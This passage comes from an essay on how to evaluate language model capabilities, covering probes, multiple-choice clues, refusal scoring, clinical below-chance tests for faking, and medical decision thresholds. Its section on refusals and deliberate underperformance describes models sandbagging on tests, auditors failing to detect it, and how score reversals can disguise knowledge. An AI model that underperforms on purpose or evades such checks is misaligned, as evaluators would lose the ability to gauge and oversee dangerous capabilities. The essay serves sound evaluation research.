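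For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck explains few of these cases if there are many wrong answers. The questions about spouses averaged more than 200 graded answers each, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. It would do so more often for questions like the one about the bus, which drew only a few different answers.

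### What a trained probe shows about the model

The probe learns from labeled examples, so its success might come from that training and not from information in the model. Gekhman and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the people and companies in the training questions separate from those in the test. They also trained other classifiers on the wording of the questions and answers, without the model's internal activity. These classifiers got at least 95% right on the training examples but about 50% on new ones, the same as guessing, while the probe got 64% on the new ones. Wording therefore doesn't explain the probe's success, although Laubrock's probes for AI-written text did no better than simple word counts.

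A probe may also learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct answer from the model with a wrong one it had also produced.

So the models' internal activity contains information about which answers are right, but it is less clear that the models can use it. The probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions, whereas the models gave their own verdicts in response to a prompt that the researchers had not tried hard to improve. Better prompts or further training might close part of the gap. The practical meaning also depends on what access someone has to the model. A person who can download it and has a set of labeled answers can train a probe to sort new answers, which isn't possible through a chat window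 alone.

Using a probe to choose answers helped only modestly. When the models built each answer from the most likely next token, they got 21.2% of the questions right on average. Picking the answer with the highest probe score out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Production failed in two ways. The 1,000 answers included a right one for only 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked a wrong answer for almost half of those. When the researchers added the missing right answers, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

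### One right answer among a thousand wrong ones

The second failure is to be expected even from a good judge. In the equal-width model, if the evidence for the right answer is x, a wrong answer falls below it with probability Φ(x). If there are n wrong answers and their evidence is independent, all of them fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the chance that the right answer comes first:

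P(n) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ⁿ dx,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and the integral runs over all values of x. With one wrong answer, this is the forced-choice formula Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Wrong answers | Chance that the right answer comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 12% |

If a judge scores the right answer above a random wrong one about 92% of the time, then about 79 out of 1,000 wrong answers will still score higher than the right one. The highest score among 1,000 wrong answers is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above their mean, so the judge needs a d′ of about 3.2, or an AUC of nearly 0.99, for an even chance of ranking the right answer first. A model can therefore have a high average K and still rarely have a K* of 1.

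The calculation treats the wrong answers as independent and equally plausible. Real wrong answers often repeat the same mistake or are obviously wrong, which leaves fewer plausible alternatives to the right one. But the calculation also assumes that the right answer is among the candidates, and a model that has to produce an answer must first come up with it. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a plan has five steps, each with one right option and ten wrong ones, a judge with a d′ of 2 gets all five right only about 12% of the time, unless it can notice and fix mistakes along the way.

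A reliable outside check makes rare right answers usable. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 300 attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time, and the check will identify it. A programmer can check an answer by running the code, but a check that takes a week in a laboratory is much less useful. No check helps if the right answer never appears. Gekhman and colleagues found that models failed to produce some facts in 1,000 tries, even though they had encoded them internally.

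### Clues in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test fails to measure recognition if the options give the answer away, because a model can then pass without knowing the subject. Chandak and colleagues looked for such clues by training a small model to choose among the options without seeing the questions. They found some in MMLU and stronger ones in other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, their model got 41% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, it got 83%. A language model wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes the problem worse.

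These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses during a normal test. The same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options when Chandak and colleagues prompted it to choose without training it first. A model that sees the question may also answer from knowledge and ignore the clues.

Chandak and colleagues then compared ways of scoring another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics. As the standard, they used the model's open answers, graded by a program that recognizes equivalent formulas. They measured each method's question-by-question agreement with this standard using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but got the open question wrong.

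The model scored about 50% when it was shown one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct, and about 52% when it wrote open answers. Despite the similar totals, agreement on individual questions was only 0.43, so the two methods often gave credit for different questions.

Low agreement does not by itself show that the model used clues in the options, because a model that recognizes answers it can't produce would also do better on multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues want to measure production, so they count both recognition and the use of clues as errors. A tester who wants to measure recognition has to remove only the clues. Using the model's own mistakes as the wrong options, as Gekhman and colleagues did, makes the options harder to tell apart. The tester can then confirm that few clues remain by using a classifier that is given only the options.

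To test whether a model can produce a right answer, Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers an open question and a second model compares the response with the answer key. Even a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached agreement of 0.97 on the mathematics questions. DeepSeek v3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 when it judged answers without it. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% when models had to answer without answer options.

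Answer matching works only for questions with a single right answer that doesn't depend on the options. Removing questions that didn't qualify cut the two natural-language tests by more than half. Answer matching also can't grade a program or plan that could take many correct forms. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, answer matching therefore suits questions of fact better than long tasks.

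### Did generation ever outrun understanding?

In 2023, the gap seemed to run the other way. West, Lu and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models learn to generate better than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in two forms, such as writing a summary and choosing the correct summary from a list. Paid workers did only the choosing tasks, and the human score for generating came from workers' ratings of the human-written reference answers supplied with the tasks. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one of the models beat people at generating but did worse than people at choosing, and on seven of those sets both models did. Models also made mistakes when answering questions about text they had just written.

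The models' ability to choose the right answer depended heavily on the wrong options. In one summarizing task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones were on unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people did well in both cases.

West and colleagues hypothesize that a person who generates answers as well as a given model would recognize right answers better than the model does. This can be true even if the model recognizes answers better than it generates them. In the image tasks, the systems that chose between pictures scored higher than the one that generated pictures, but lower than people. Later studies mostly compare a model's two abilities with each other, so finding that recognition is stronger does not necessarily contradict the older result.

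#### Facts

Recent evidence clearly suggests that models recognise facts more easily than they produce them. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight small open models on ten rewordings of each. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them, though production usually caught up with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off higher. When they were retrained with a new answer replacing the old one, they produced only the new answer but confirmed both. Training that stops a model from stating a fact may therefore leave it able to confirm that fact.

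The gap also appears in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. These rates give a d′ of 2.0. At that d′, the formula for many wrong answers gives a 49% chance of picking the right score over 30 equally plausible wrong ones. The close match with the observed rate may be a coincidence, since the same averages could come from a model that knows some games perfectly and others hardly at all. Letting the model reason more did not close the gap.

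Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured stored knowledge without probes. They showed models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a fact, and had them complete it or answer a question about it. By this test, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced this to 11–12%.

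Part of that difference comes from the definitions. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it correctly answers all four questions about the fact, two wordings in each direction. Their results by direction are harder to attribute to definitions. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (for example, where Oasis played its first concert) and 74% when the question reversed it (which band first played at that club). In multiple choice, none of the 13 models did notably worse on reversed questions and nine did better, although the wrong options may have been easier to rule out in the reversed questions.

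Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, models may produce some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a probe. Reasoning let models built for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. A model may therefore score low on producing facts because testers stopped too soon or asked the question in the wrong way.

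#### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics, reasoning models can be better at solving problems than at spotting flawed solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right final answer. They shuffled the steps, removed a necessary one, left out a premise from the question or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but caught only between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions. The difference was small among 195 people tested on easier problems, who solved 81% and caught 75% of the flaws.

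The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the final answers matched, a check that can't reveal flawed reasoning. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution and credited it with an equation it did not contain. To test this explanation in open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activity produced by a right final answer with that produced by a wrong one. This often changed the verdict, so the final answer was influencing how the models judged the reasoning. On this kind of problem, a model may recognize a right answer *by* producing it, in which case the two scores do not measure separate abilities.

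The comparison with people changes when it includes correct solutions. People accepted 83% of these and, given the flaws they missed, had a d′ of 1.6. Every model accepted at least 90.5%, so Claude Fable 5's d′ was at least 2.3. The strongest model was therefore better than people at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, even though its gap between solving and grading was larger than theirs. People also caught only about half of the missing steps, but whether a skipped step makes a solution wrong is partly a matter of convention.

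A model can get better at solving problems without getting better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models only to generate solutions hardly improved their ability to check them, and sometimes reduced it. Training them to check solutions did improve this ability, including on solutions from other models.

Models also have particular trouble recognising their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged a fixed set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others'. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for a model's own answers, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's mistakes were. A judge that accepts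 20% of other models' mistakes would accept 37% of its own at the lower figure and 68% at the higher one. A recognition score based on mistakes the model did not make can therefore overstate how well it would check its own work.

#### Quality

Models can often choose a better answer over their own when shown both. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write as people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930 might have written, for example as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. For answers that scored below half marks, it then had the same model choose between its own answer and a real text from the period. The reasoning models chose the real text 71–84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

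Underwood and colleagues contrast this result with West and colleagues' finding, and suggest that writing in a historical voice may be unusually hard to do and easy to criticize, or that training models to reason has changed how the two abilities compare. But the test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people who write equally well would choose better.

The choice may also have been easier because Underwood and colleagues used only answers that their grading had already marked as weak. A separate classifier could still tell the reasoning models' writing from authentic text, so a model could have picked the real passage because it did not read like machine writing, without judging whether its content suited the period. Pairing a weak machine-written answer with a strong one would help show whether models were judging content or style.

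## Refusals and deliberate underperformance

The measures described so far assume that the model answers every question and tries to get it right. Some models refuse, and a model could also fail on purpose.

### Three scores from one test

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and refuses the other 40. Its score depends on what the tester assumes about the refusals.

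| Treatment of refusals | Score | What the tester assumes about the 40 refused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 = 40% | The model would have got them all wrong |
| Drop them | 40/60 = 67% | The model would have done as well on them as on the others |
| Give a range | 40% to 80% | Nothing |

Counting refusals as failures makes sense if the tester wants to know how much help an ordinary user gets. The resulting score is the lowest estimate of the model's ability that the results allow.

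Dropping the refusals avoids biasing the score only if they are unrelated to what the model knows, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". If the model mostly refuses questions that are too hard for it, 67% is too high. If it refuses when it recognizes a dangerous detail, which takes some knowledge, 67% may be too low. Other refusals depend on something other than knowledge. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified refusals by citing an American computer-crime law and a web address that seemed to belong to a real website.

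A weaker assumption is that refusals are unrelated to knowledge within each subject. Say that half the questions are about general biology, where the model refuses 5 and gets 35 of the other 45 right. The other half are about pathogens, where it refuses 35 and gets 5 of the other 15 right. The totals are the same as before, but the success rates on answered questions are 78% and 33%, which average 56%. The simple 67% was too high because most of the answered questions came from the model's better subject.

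The range from 40% to 80% needs no such assumption. Its width equals the share of refusals, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If stronger safeguards are required at a score of 85%, the model is below the threshold even if it could have answered every refused question correctly, but if they are required at 60%, it could be above or below. The problem is smaller when refusals are rare. On the hardest tasks in the cybersecurity study, GPT-5.2 refused 13% and most other models refused almost none.

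All three treatments require the tester to know which replies are refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looks for phrases such as "I cannot", grades only the other replies and records the refusal rate separately. Reporting both numbers lets readers work out every row of the table, but a phrase search misses replies that withhold help without openly refusing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies into four grades and doesn't count one of them, "compliant but unhelpful", as refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions", which can leave out the dangerous part of an answer.

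If a grader marks 25 of the 40 withheld answers as wrong, the results are 40 right, 45 wrong and 15 refused, and the range shrinks to 40–55%. If the model could have answered all 40 withheld questions correctly, its true ability is 80%, well above that range. Testers who want a reliable upper limit should therefore count doubtful replies as refusals.

### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

A helpful-only model can answer the questions the released model refused. If it gets 40 of the 60 answered questions and 28 of the 40 refused questions right, it scores 68%. That score estimates what a user could obtain by getting past the released model's refusals.

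However, the helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its refusals. Anthropic describes it as one of several versions that exist during training, and the released version may have had training that the helpful-only one lacks. Laubrock's experiments showed that post-training can improve or damage a model's ability to use its knowledge. Testers can check for such differences by comparing the two versions' scores on the 60 questions that both answered. If the helpful-only model gets only 30 of them right, its 28 correct answers to the refused questions are weak evidence of the released model's ability. Similar scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because the refused questions may cover different material.

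A helpful-only model can also hold back without refusing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training only against explicit refusals could lead to hidden underperformance. The model would then answer all 100 questions and get a score that looked precise but was too low.

Another option is to write the first words of the reply, so that the model continues from them instead of refusing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used this method on models with some parameters removed. Some of these models refused nearly everything, even when asked only to recognize or explain harm. The supplied words must not give away any of the answer.

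Giving credit for a question if either of two versions of a model gets it right inflates the score. If both versions guess independently on four-option questions, each gets 25% on average, but at least one is right 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44% of the time.

### Fewer right answers than guessing

Psychologists have long assessed people who may be faking blindness, deafness or memory loss, often for money or a lighter sentence. *The Victoria Symptom Validity Test* (Slick, 1996) traces the standard method to a 1965 report on a three-choice test for hysterical blindness. Loren Pankratz and colleagues adapted it to deafness in 1975, and Pankratz adapted it to memory in 1983. In the memory test, patients saw one of two colored lights come on, did another task for 15 seconds, and then had to say which light it had been. Someone who had truly forgotten would be right about half the time.

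With 50 such questions, the chance that a guesser gets 15 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰, summed from k = 0 to 15, ≈ 0.003,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50. Anyone who scores this low almost certainly has information about which answers are right. If the person knows a share q of the answers, deliberately misses all of those and guesses the rest, the expected score is (1 − q)/2. A score of 30% then implies that q is about 0.4, or 20 of the 50 answers. The person knows more than that if some of the right answers were deliberate too.

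The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* treats such scores as a sign that someone deliberately avoided the right answer, and as support for a finding of faking when that person has something to gain. A capability test doesn't need to establish intent. A model that gets 15 out of 50 has relevant knowledge, whether it was trained to fail, told to fail or mixed up the labels.

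The probability of scoring so low by guessing has to include all scores at least as low as the one observed. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) instead calls a score suspiciously low if the probability of *exactly* that score is 5% or less. On a test with 100 two-option questions, the probability of guessing exactly 45 right answers is 4.8%, so this rule flags anyone with 45 or fewer. An honest guesser scores that low 18% of the time.

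The probability of getting a low score by guessing is also different from the probability that the person is honest. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes a man who said he couldn't remember stabbing his girlfriend. He got 14 of 20 two-option questions about the crime wrong, and guessing produces a result at least that bad just under 6% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That doesn't follow, because the chance also depends on how many such claims are genuine and how often fakers score this low. If half of the claims are genuine and half of fakers score this low, the chance is 10%, and it rises to 51% if nine in ten claims are genuine. Other evidence in the case also pointed to faking.

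The method works only if someone without the knowledge would be right half the time. If the wrong answers sounded more plausible, that person could score below 50% by picking them. For the amnesia test, ten psychologists therefore chose the more plausible answer to each of 25 draft questions, and the five questions whose options weren't equally plausible were dropped. Tests of models should also randomize the order of the options, so that a preference for one position can't push the score below chance.

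Fakers rarely score significantly below chance, and some psychologists want a looser standard. At the usual 5% level, a score of 18 or lower out of 50 counts as below chance. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a 20% level, which raises the limit to 21. The higher limit would catch more fakers, but it would also flag 16% of honest guessers.

### Why careful fakers escape

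A score near 50% on a two-option test could come from someone who doesn't know the answers, or from someone who knows them and mixes right and wrong ones. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies, checking for below-chance scores catches 40–60% of fakers, while about 95% of genuine cases pass. About 40% of participants deliberately choose wrong answers, and 45–50% expect that strategy to be detected and try to answer at random.

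Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red–green color blindness on 100 trials in which they had to pick the green square, and analyzed the 73 who had tried to look random. In the standard version, the number of right answers distinguished students from simulated guessing with an AUC of only 0.53. The number of switches between right and wrong answers did better, at 0.69, because people switch too often when they try to be random. This clue is less promising for language models, because the sampling software makes the random choice if a model gives both options equal probability.

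In another version, the squares varied in how faint they were. Faintness makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green, but accuracy varied with it for 28% of the fakers, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. People can also be tempted to fail too often when a test seems hard. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) reports more below-chance scores on the sections that seemed harder, among 1,032 people examined in one private forensic practice.

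An even more careful faker stays above chance and imitates someone with modest ability. Clinicians can sometimes catch this with a memory test so easy that patients with real brain damage do well on it. The AACN statement notes that the cutoffs on such tests usually let at least 90% of people with significant impairments pass, and that passing may not rule out faking. Dangerous-capability tests are hard by design, so a mediocre score on one isn't suspicious in itself.

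Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the clinical method on three small language models, with 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Qwen and Phi mostly gave the same answers as they had without the instruction. Llama did worse, but mainly because it chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. On physics questions where the fifth option was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

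Qwen and Phi could still avoid right answers when given the more specific instruction to choose the option least likely to be correct. They scored well below chance in most subjects, and Qwen answered 2.4% of economics questions correctly. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), again found a preference for certain answer positions. Larger models may underperform in other ways.

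*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether a pattern of answers is valid before interpreting the score, as some clinical questionnaires do. That check would have shown that Llama's score was a poor measure of its knowledge, but it would not have measured that knowledge.

### When the ranking itself is unreliable

AUC doesn't depend on where a model puts its cut-off, but a model can still change its AUC by reordering its scores.

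Suppose a model scores statements by its log-odds of "True", and its scores for true and false statements are mirror images around zero. Its honest AUC is A. It then reverses the sign of the score for a random share f of the statements. In a pair of one true and one false statement, the true one ranks higher with probability A if the model reverses neither score and 1 − A if it reverses both. If it reverses just one, the two scores come from the same distribution and the probability is ½. Altogether,

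AUC = (1 − f)²A + f²(1 − A) + f(1 − f) = A + f(1 − 2A).

If a model has an AUC of 0.93 when it answers honestly, reversing every score gives 0.07, which reveals its knowledge as clearly as a below-chance test score does. Reversing half the scores gives 0.50, the same as for a model that knows nothing, and reversing 30% gives 0.67, which looks like the result of a weak but honest model. Forced choice has the same weakness, and d′ also falls. A high AUC is therefore good evidence of knowledge, provided the wording doesn't hint at the answers, but a low AUC is evidence of ignorance only if the model was cooperating. Cooperation is hard to establish, since Taylor and colleagues found that auditors could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from others.

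A probe might do better because it doesn't rely on the model's answers. To avoid right answers selectively, a model has to identify them, so its internal activity should contain that information at some point. Laubrock's probe found such information in a model whose own answers were worse than chance, although that model wasn't failing on purpose. But a probe may find nothing in a model that always picks the fifth option, because that model may never identify the right answer.

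A probe trained on a subject where the model cooperates may also fail on a subject where it doesn't. Even a probe that works can't show why the model's answers are worse than the probe's. Gekhman and colleagues' probes outperformed the models' own scores, though nobody had told those models to fail. Taylor and colleagues instead tried probes for signs of deception, but these also wrongly flagged models that were not holding back. A good probe score can still show that the model has information its answers don't reveal, even if the tester doesn't know why.

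## How medicine sets thresholds for acting on a test

Even with a trustworthy score, someone must decide when to act on it. Doctors face this problem whenever they decide whether to treat a patient based on a test. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the share of healthy people a test correctly clears (one minus the false-alarm rate) "specificity".

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use breast X-rays to illustrate the problem. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. One who acts at 2% might find 95 and wrongly alarm 50. The two radiologists distinguish women with cancer from healthy women about equally well (d′ of 1.68 and 1.64). Whether finding the extra cancers is worth the extra false alarms depends on how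 many of the women have cancer and on what happens to them after each result, neither of which is determined by the quality of the X-ray.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, and let U be the value of each outcome. If no further tests are available, the expected values are

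treating: p·U(treated, ill) + (1 − p)·U(treated, healthy)

not treating: p·U(untreated, ill) + (1 − p)·U(untreated, healthy).

Let B be the benefit of needed treatment, U(treated, ill) − U(untreated, ill), and let C be the harm of needless treatment, U(untreated, healthy) − U(treated, healthy). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive, and the doctor should treat, when

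p > C/(C + B).

The reasoning is the same as for a judge's ideal criterion, except that p already includes the base rate. The threshold is 50% if B equals C and 10% if B is nine times C.

Thresholds vary widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable because it can kill quickly, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

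Thresholds also vary between doctors treating the same disease. ADNEX is a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, but that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each needed one, compared with 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

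A more effective treatment has a larger B and therefore a lower threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients a side effect assumed to be as bad as a heart attack. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

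In that example the threshold is the chance of a side effect divided by the relative reduction in risk, with no separate probability of being ill. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that Pauker and Kassirer's formula assumes the disease is separate from its consequences, as when a patient either has cancer or doesn't and treatment changes what follows. But someone who has had a blood clot and is deciding whether to stay on blood thinners wants to prevent another clot. Entering that clot in the formula as both the disease in p and the damage in B would count it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore treat the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the event, such as another clot. They also let patients weigh the outcomes, so the threshold doubles for someone who considers a serious bleed twice as bad as a clot.

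### When a test is worth doing

Doctors can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

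Both thresholds come from comparing expected values. Let H be the test's hit rate, FA its false-alarm rate and t the harm done by the test itself. Compared with doing nothing, testing and treating everyone who tests positive gains

p·H·B − (1 − p)·FA·C − t.

This is positive when p exceeds the testing threshold,

(FA·C + t) / (FA·C + H·B).

Comparing the same strategy with treating everyone gives the test-treatment threshold,

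[(1 − FA)·C − t] / [(1 − FA)·C + (1 − H)·B].

Suppose a test detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and the treatment's benefit to an ill patient (B) is nine times its harm to a healthy one (C). Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 10%. If the test is harmless, it is worth using only for patients whose risk is between 1.4% and 33%. A patient below that range stays under the 10% threshold even after a positive result, and a patient above it stays over the threshold even after a negative result, so testing them can't change the decision.

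The more harm a test does, the narrower the range of disease probabilities over which it is worth doing. If t is a tenth of C, the thresholds move to 2.7% and 30%. Once t exceeds 63% of C, the thresholds cross and test A isn't worth doing for any patient, even though it discriminates as well as before.

*Application of GRADE* describes a guideline panel on diagnosing cow's milk allergy that asked its members for both thresholds. The panel wanted to know how accurate a test had to be to move patients past either one.

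### Net benefit

A full comparison of two tests along these lines requires a value for every outcome. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, found a way to do with less. A doctor who would treat at a probability of pₜ has already revealed how needless treatment compares with needed treatment, because C/B = pₜ/(1 − pₜ). They used that ratio to charge each test for its false alarms:

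net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ),

where N is the number of patients.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Test A finds 80 of them and gives 90 false alarms, while test B finds 95 and gives 270. The tests discriminate about equally well, with a d′ of 2.12 for A and 2.17 for B, so they could almost be one test read at two cut-offs. At a treatment threshold of 5%, each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a true positive lost. Test A then has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.090/19 = 0.075, and B has 0.095 − 0.270/19 = 0.081. At a threshold of 25%, each false alarm counts as a third of a true positive lost, and A has the higher net benefit.

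| Treatment threshold | Treat no one | Treat everyone | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.200 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The unit is true positives per patient. At a threshold of 25%, using test A is worth as much as finding 50 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms, while using B is worth as much as finding only 5. B finds 15 more ill patients than A but raises 180 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra patient found. B is the better choice if the harm of a false alarm is less than a twelfth of the benefit of a true positive, which corresponds to a threshold below 7.7%.

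A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. These two lines matter because a test can discriminate well and still add little to what doctors would do without it. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors. Using it with a threshold of 10% would have meant advanced surgery for 414 of the women with malignant tumors and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have given 0.43. No model could have improved much on that, because almost half the women had cancer and the threshold was low. The difference of about 0.01 is equivalent to sparing about 130 women in every 1,000 needless advanced surgery without missing any cancers.

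### The case for AUC

Swets and colleagues argue that diagnosis can improve in two separate ways. Better evidence raises discrimination, and a better threshold makes decisions more useful at the same level of discrimination. They recommend measuring discrimination with AUC because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Swets worked on an experiment with breast X-rays that shows why it helps to separate accuracy from the choice of threshold. Six general radiologists first read 118 cases in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. Their AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 32% had cancer, the improvement could mean 42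 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms, depending on the threshold the hospital chose.

Van Calster and colleagues argue, much as Hanley and McNeil did, that a measure of discrimination shouldn't account for base rates or the seriousness of errors. They are replying to critics who object that AUC makes tests look too good when a disease is rare. They add that no AUC value by itself makes a model useful. Tests A and B support this, since they discriminate almost equally well but either can be the better choice.

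### Ranks and risks

Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, objected that AUC can miss information that ought to change a patient's treatment. AUC compares only ranks, so a pair of patients with risks of 1.0% and 1.1% can count as much as a pair with risks of 5% and 20%. For example, a substance in the blood that triples the risk of heart disease may hardly change the AUC when added to a model. Tripling one patient's ten-year risk from 1% to 3% makes no practical difference, but raising another's from 8% to 24% called for different treatment under the American guidelines of the time.

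Cook's main evidence came from the Women's Health Study, which followed 26,901 healthy women for about ten years. A model based on age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol had an AUC of 0.77. Adding HDL, the "good" cholesterol, raised it only to 0.78. Yet about a third of the women whose estimated risk had been between 5% and 20% moved to a different risk category. Of the 1,920 women in the whole study who changed category, all but six moved to one that better matched how often women in their group became ill. When Cook added a random number to the model instead of HDL, only about 1% of women changed category, and about half of those changes were improvements.

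Predictions of future illness also have a ceiling on their AUC that diagnoses don't have. Suppose half the people in a town have a 5% risk of heart disease and the other half have a 15% risk, and a model gives everyone the correct risk. Among 1,000 people, 75 of the 100 who fall ill come from the high-risk half, but so do 425 of the 900 who stay well. The AUC is 0.64, though nobody could predict better without knowing the future. Cook cites a calculation that puts the ceiling at 0.83 when risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

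Cook therefore wanted researchers to check calibration as well, which matters for any rule that compares a patient's risk with a treatment threshold. In the ovarian study, ADNEX ranked tumors very well but underestimated their risk, and 23% more were malignant than it predicted. Some women whose true risk was above 10% would have received an estimate below 10% and a smaller operation.

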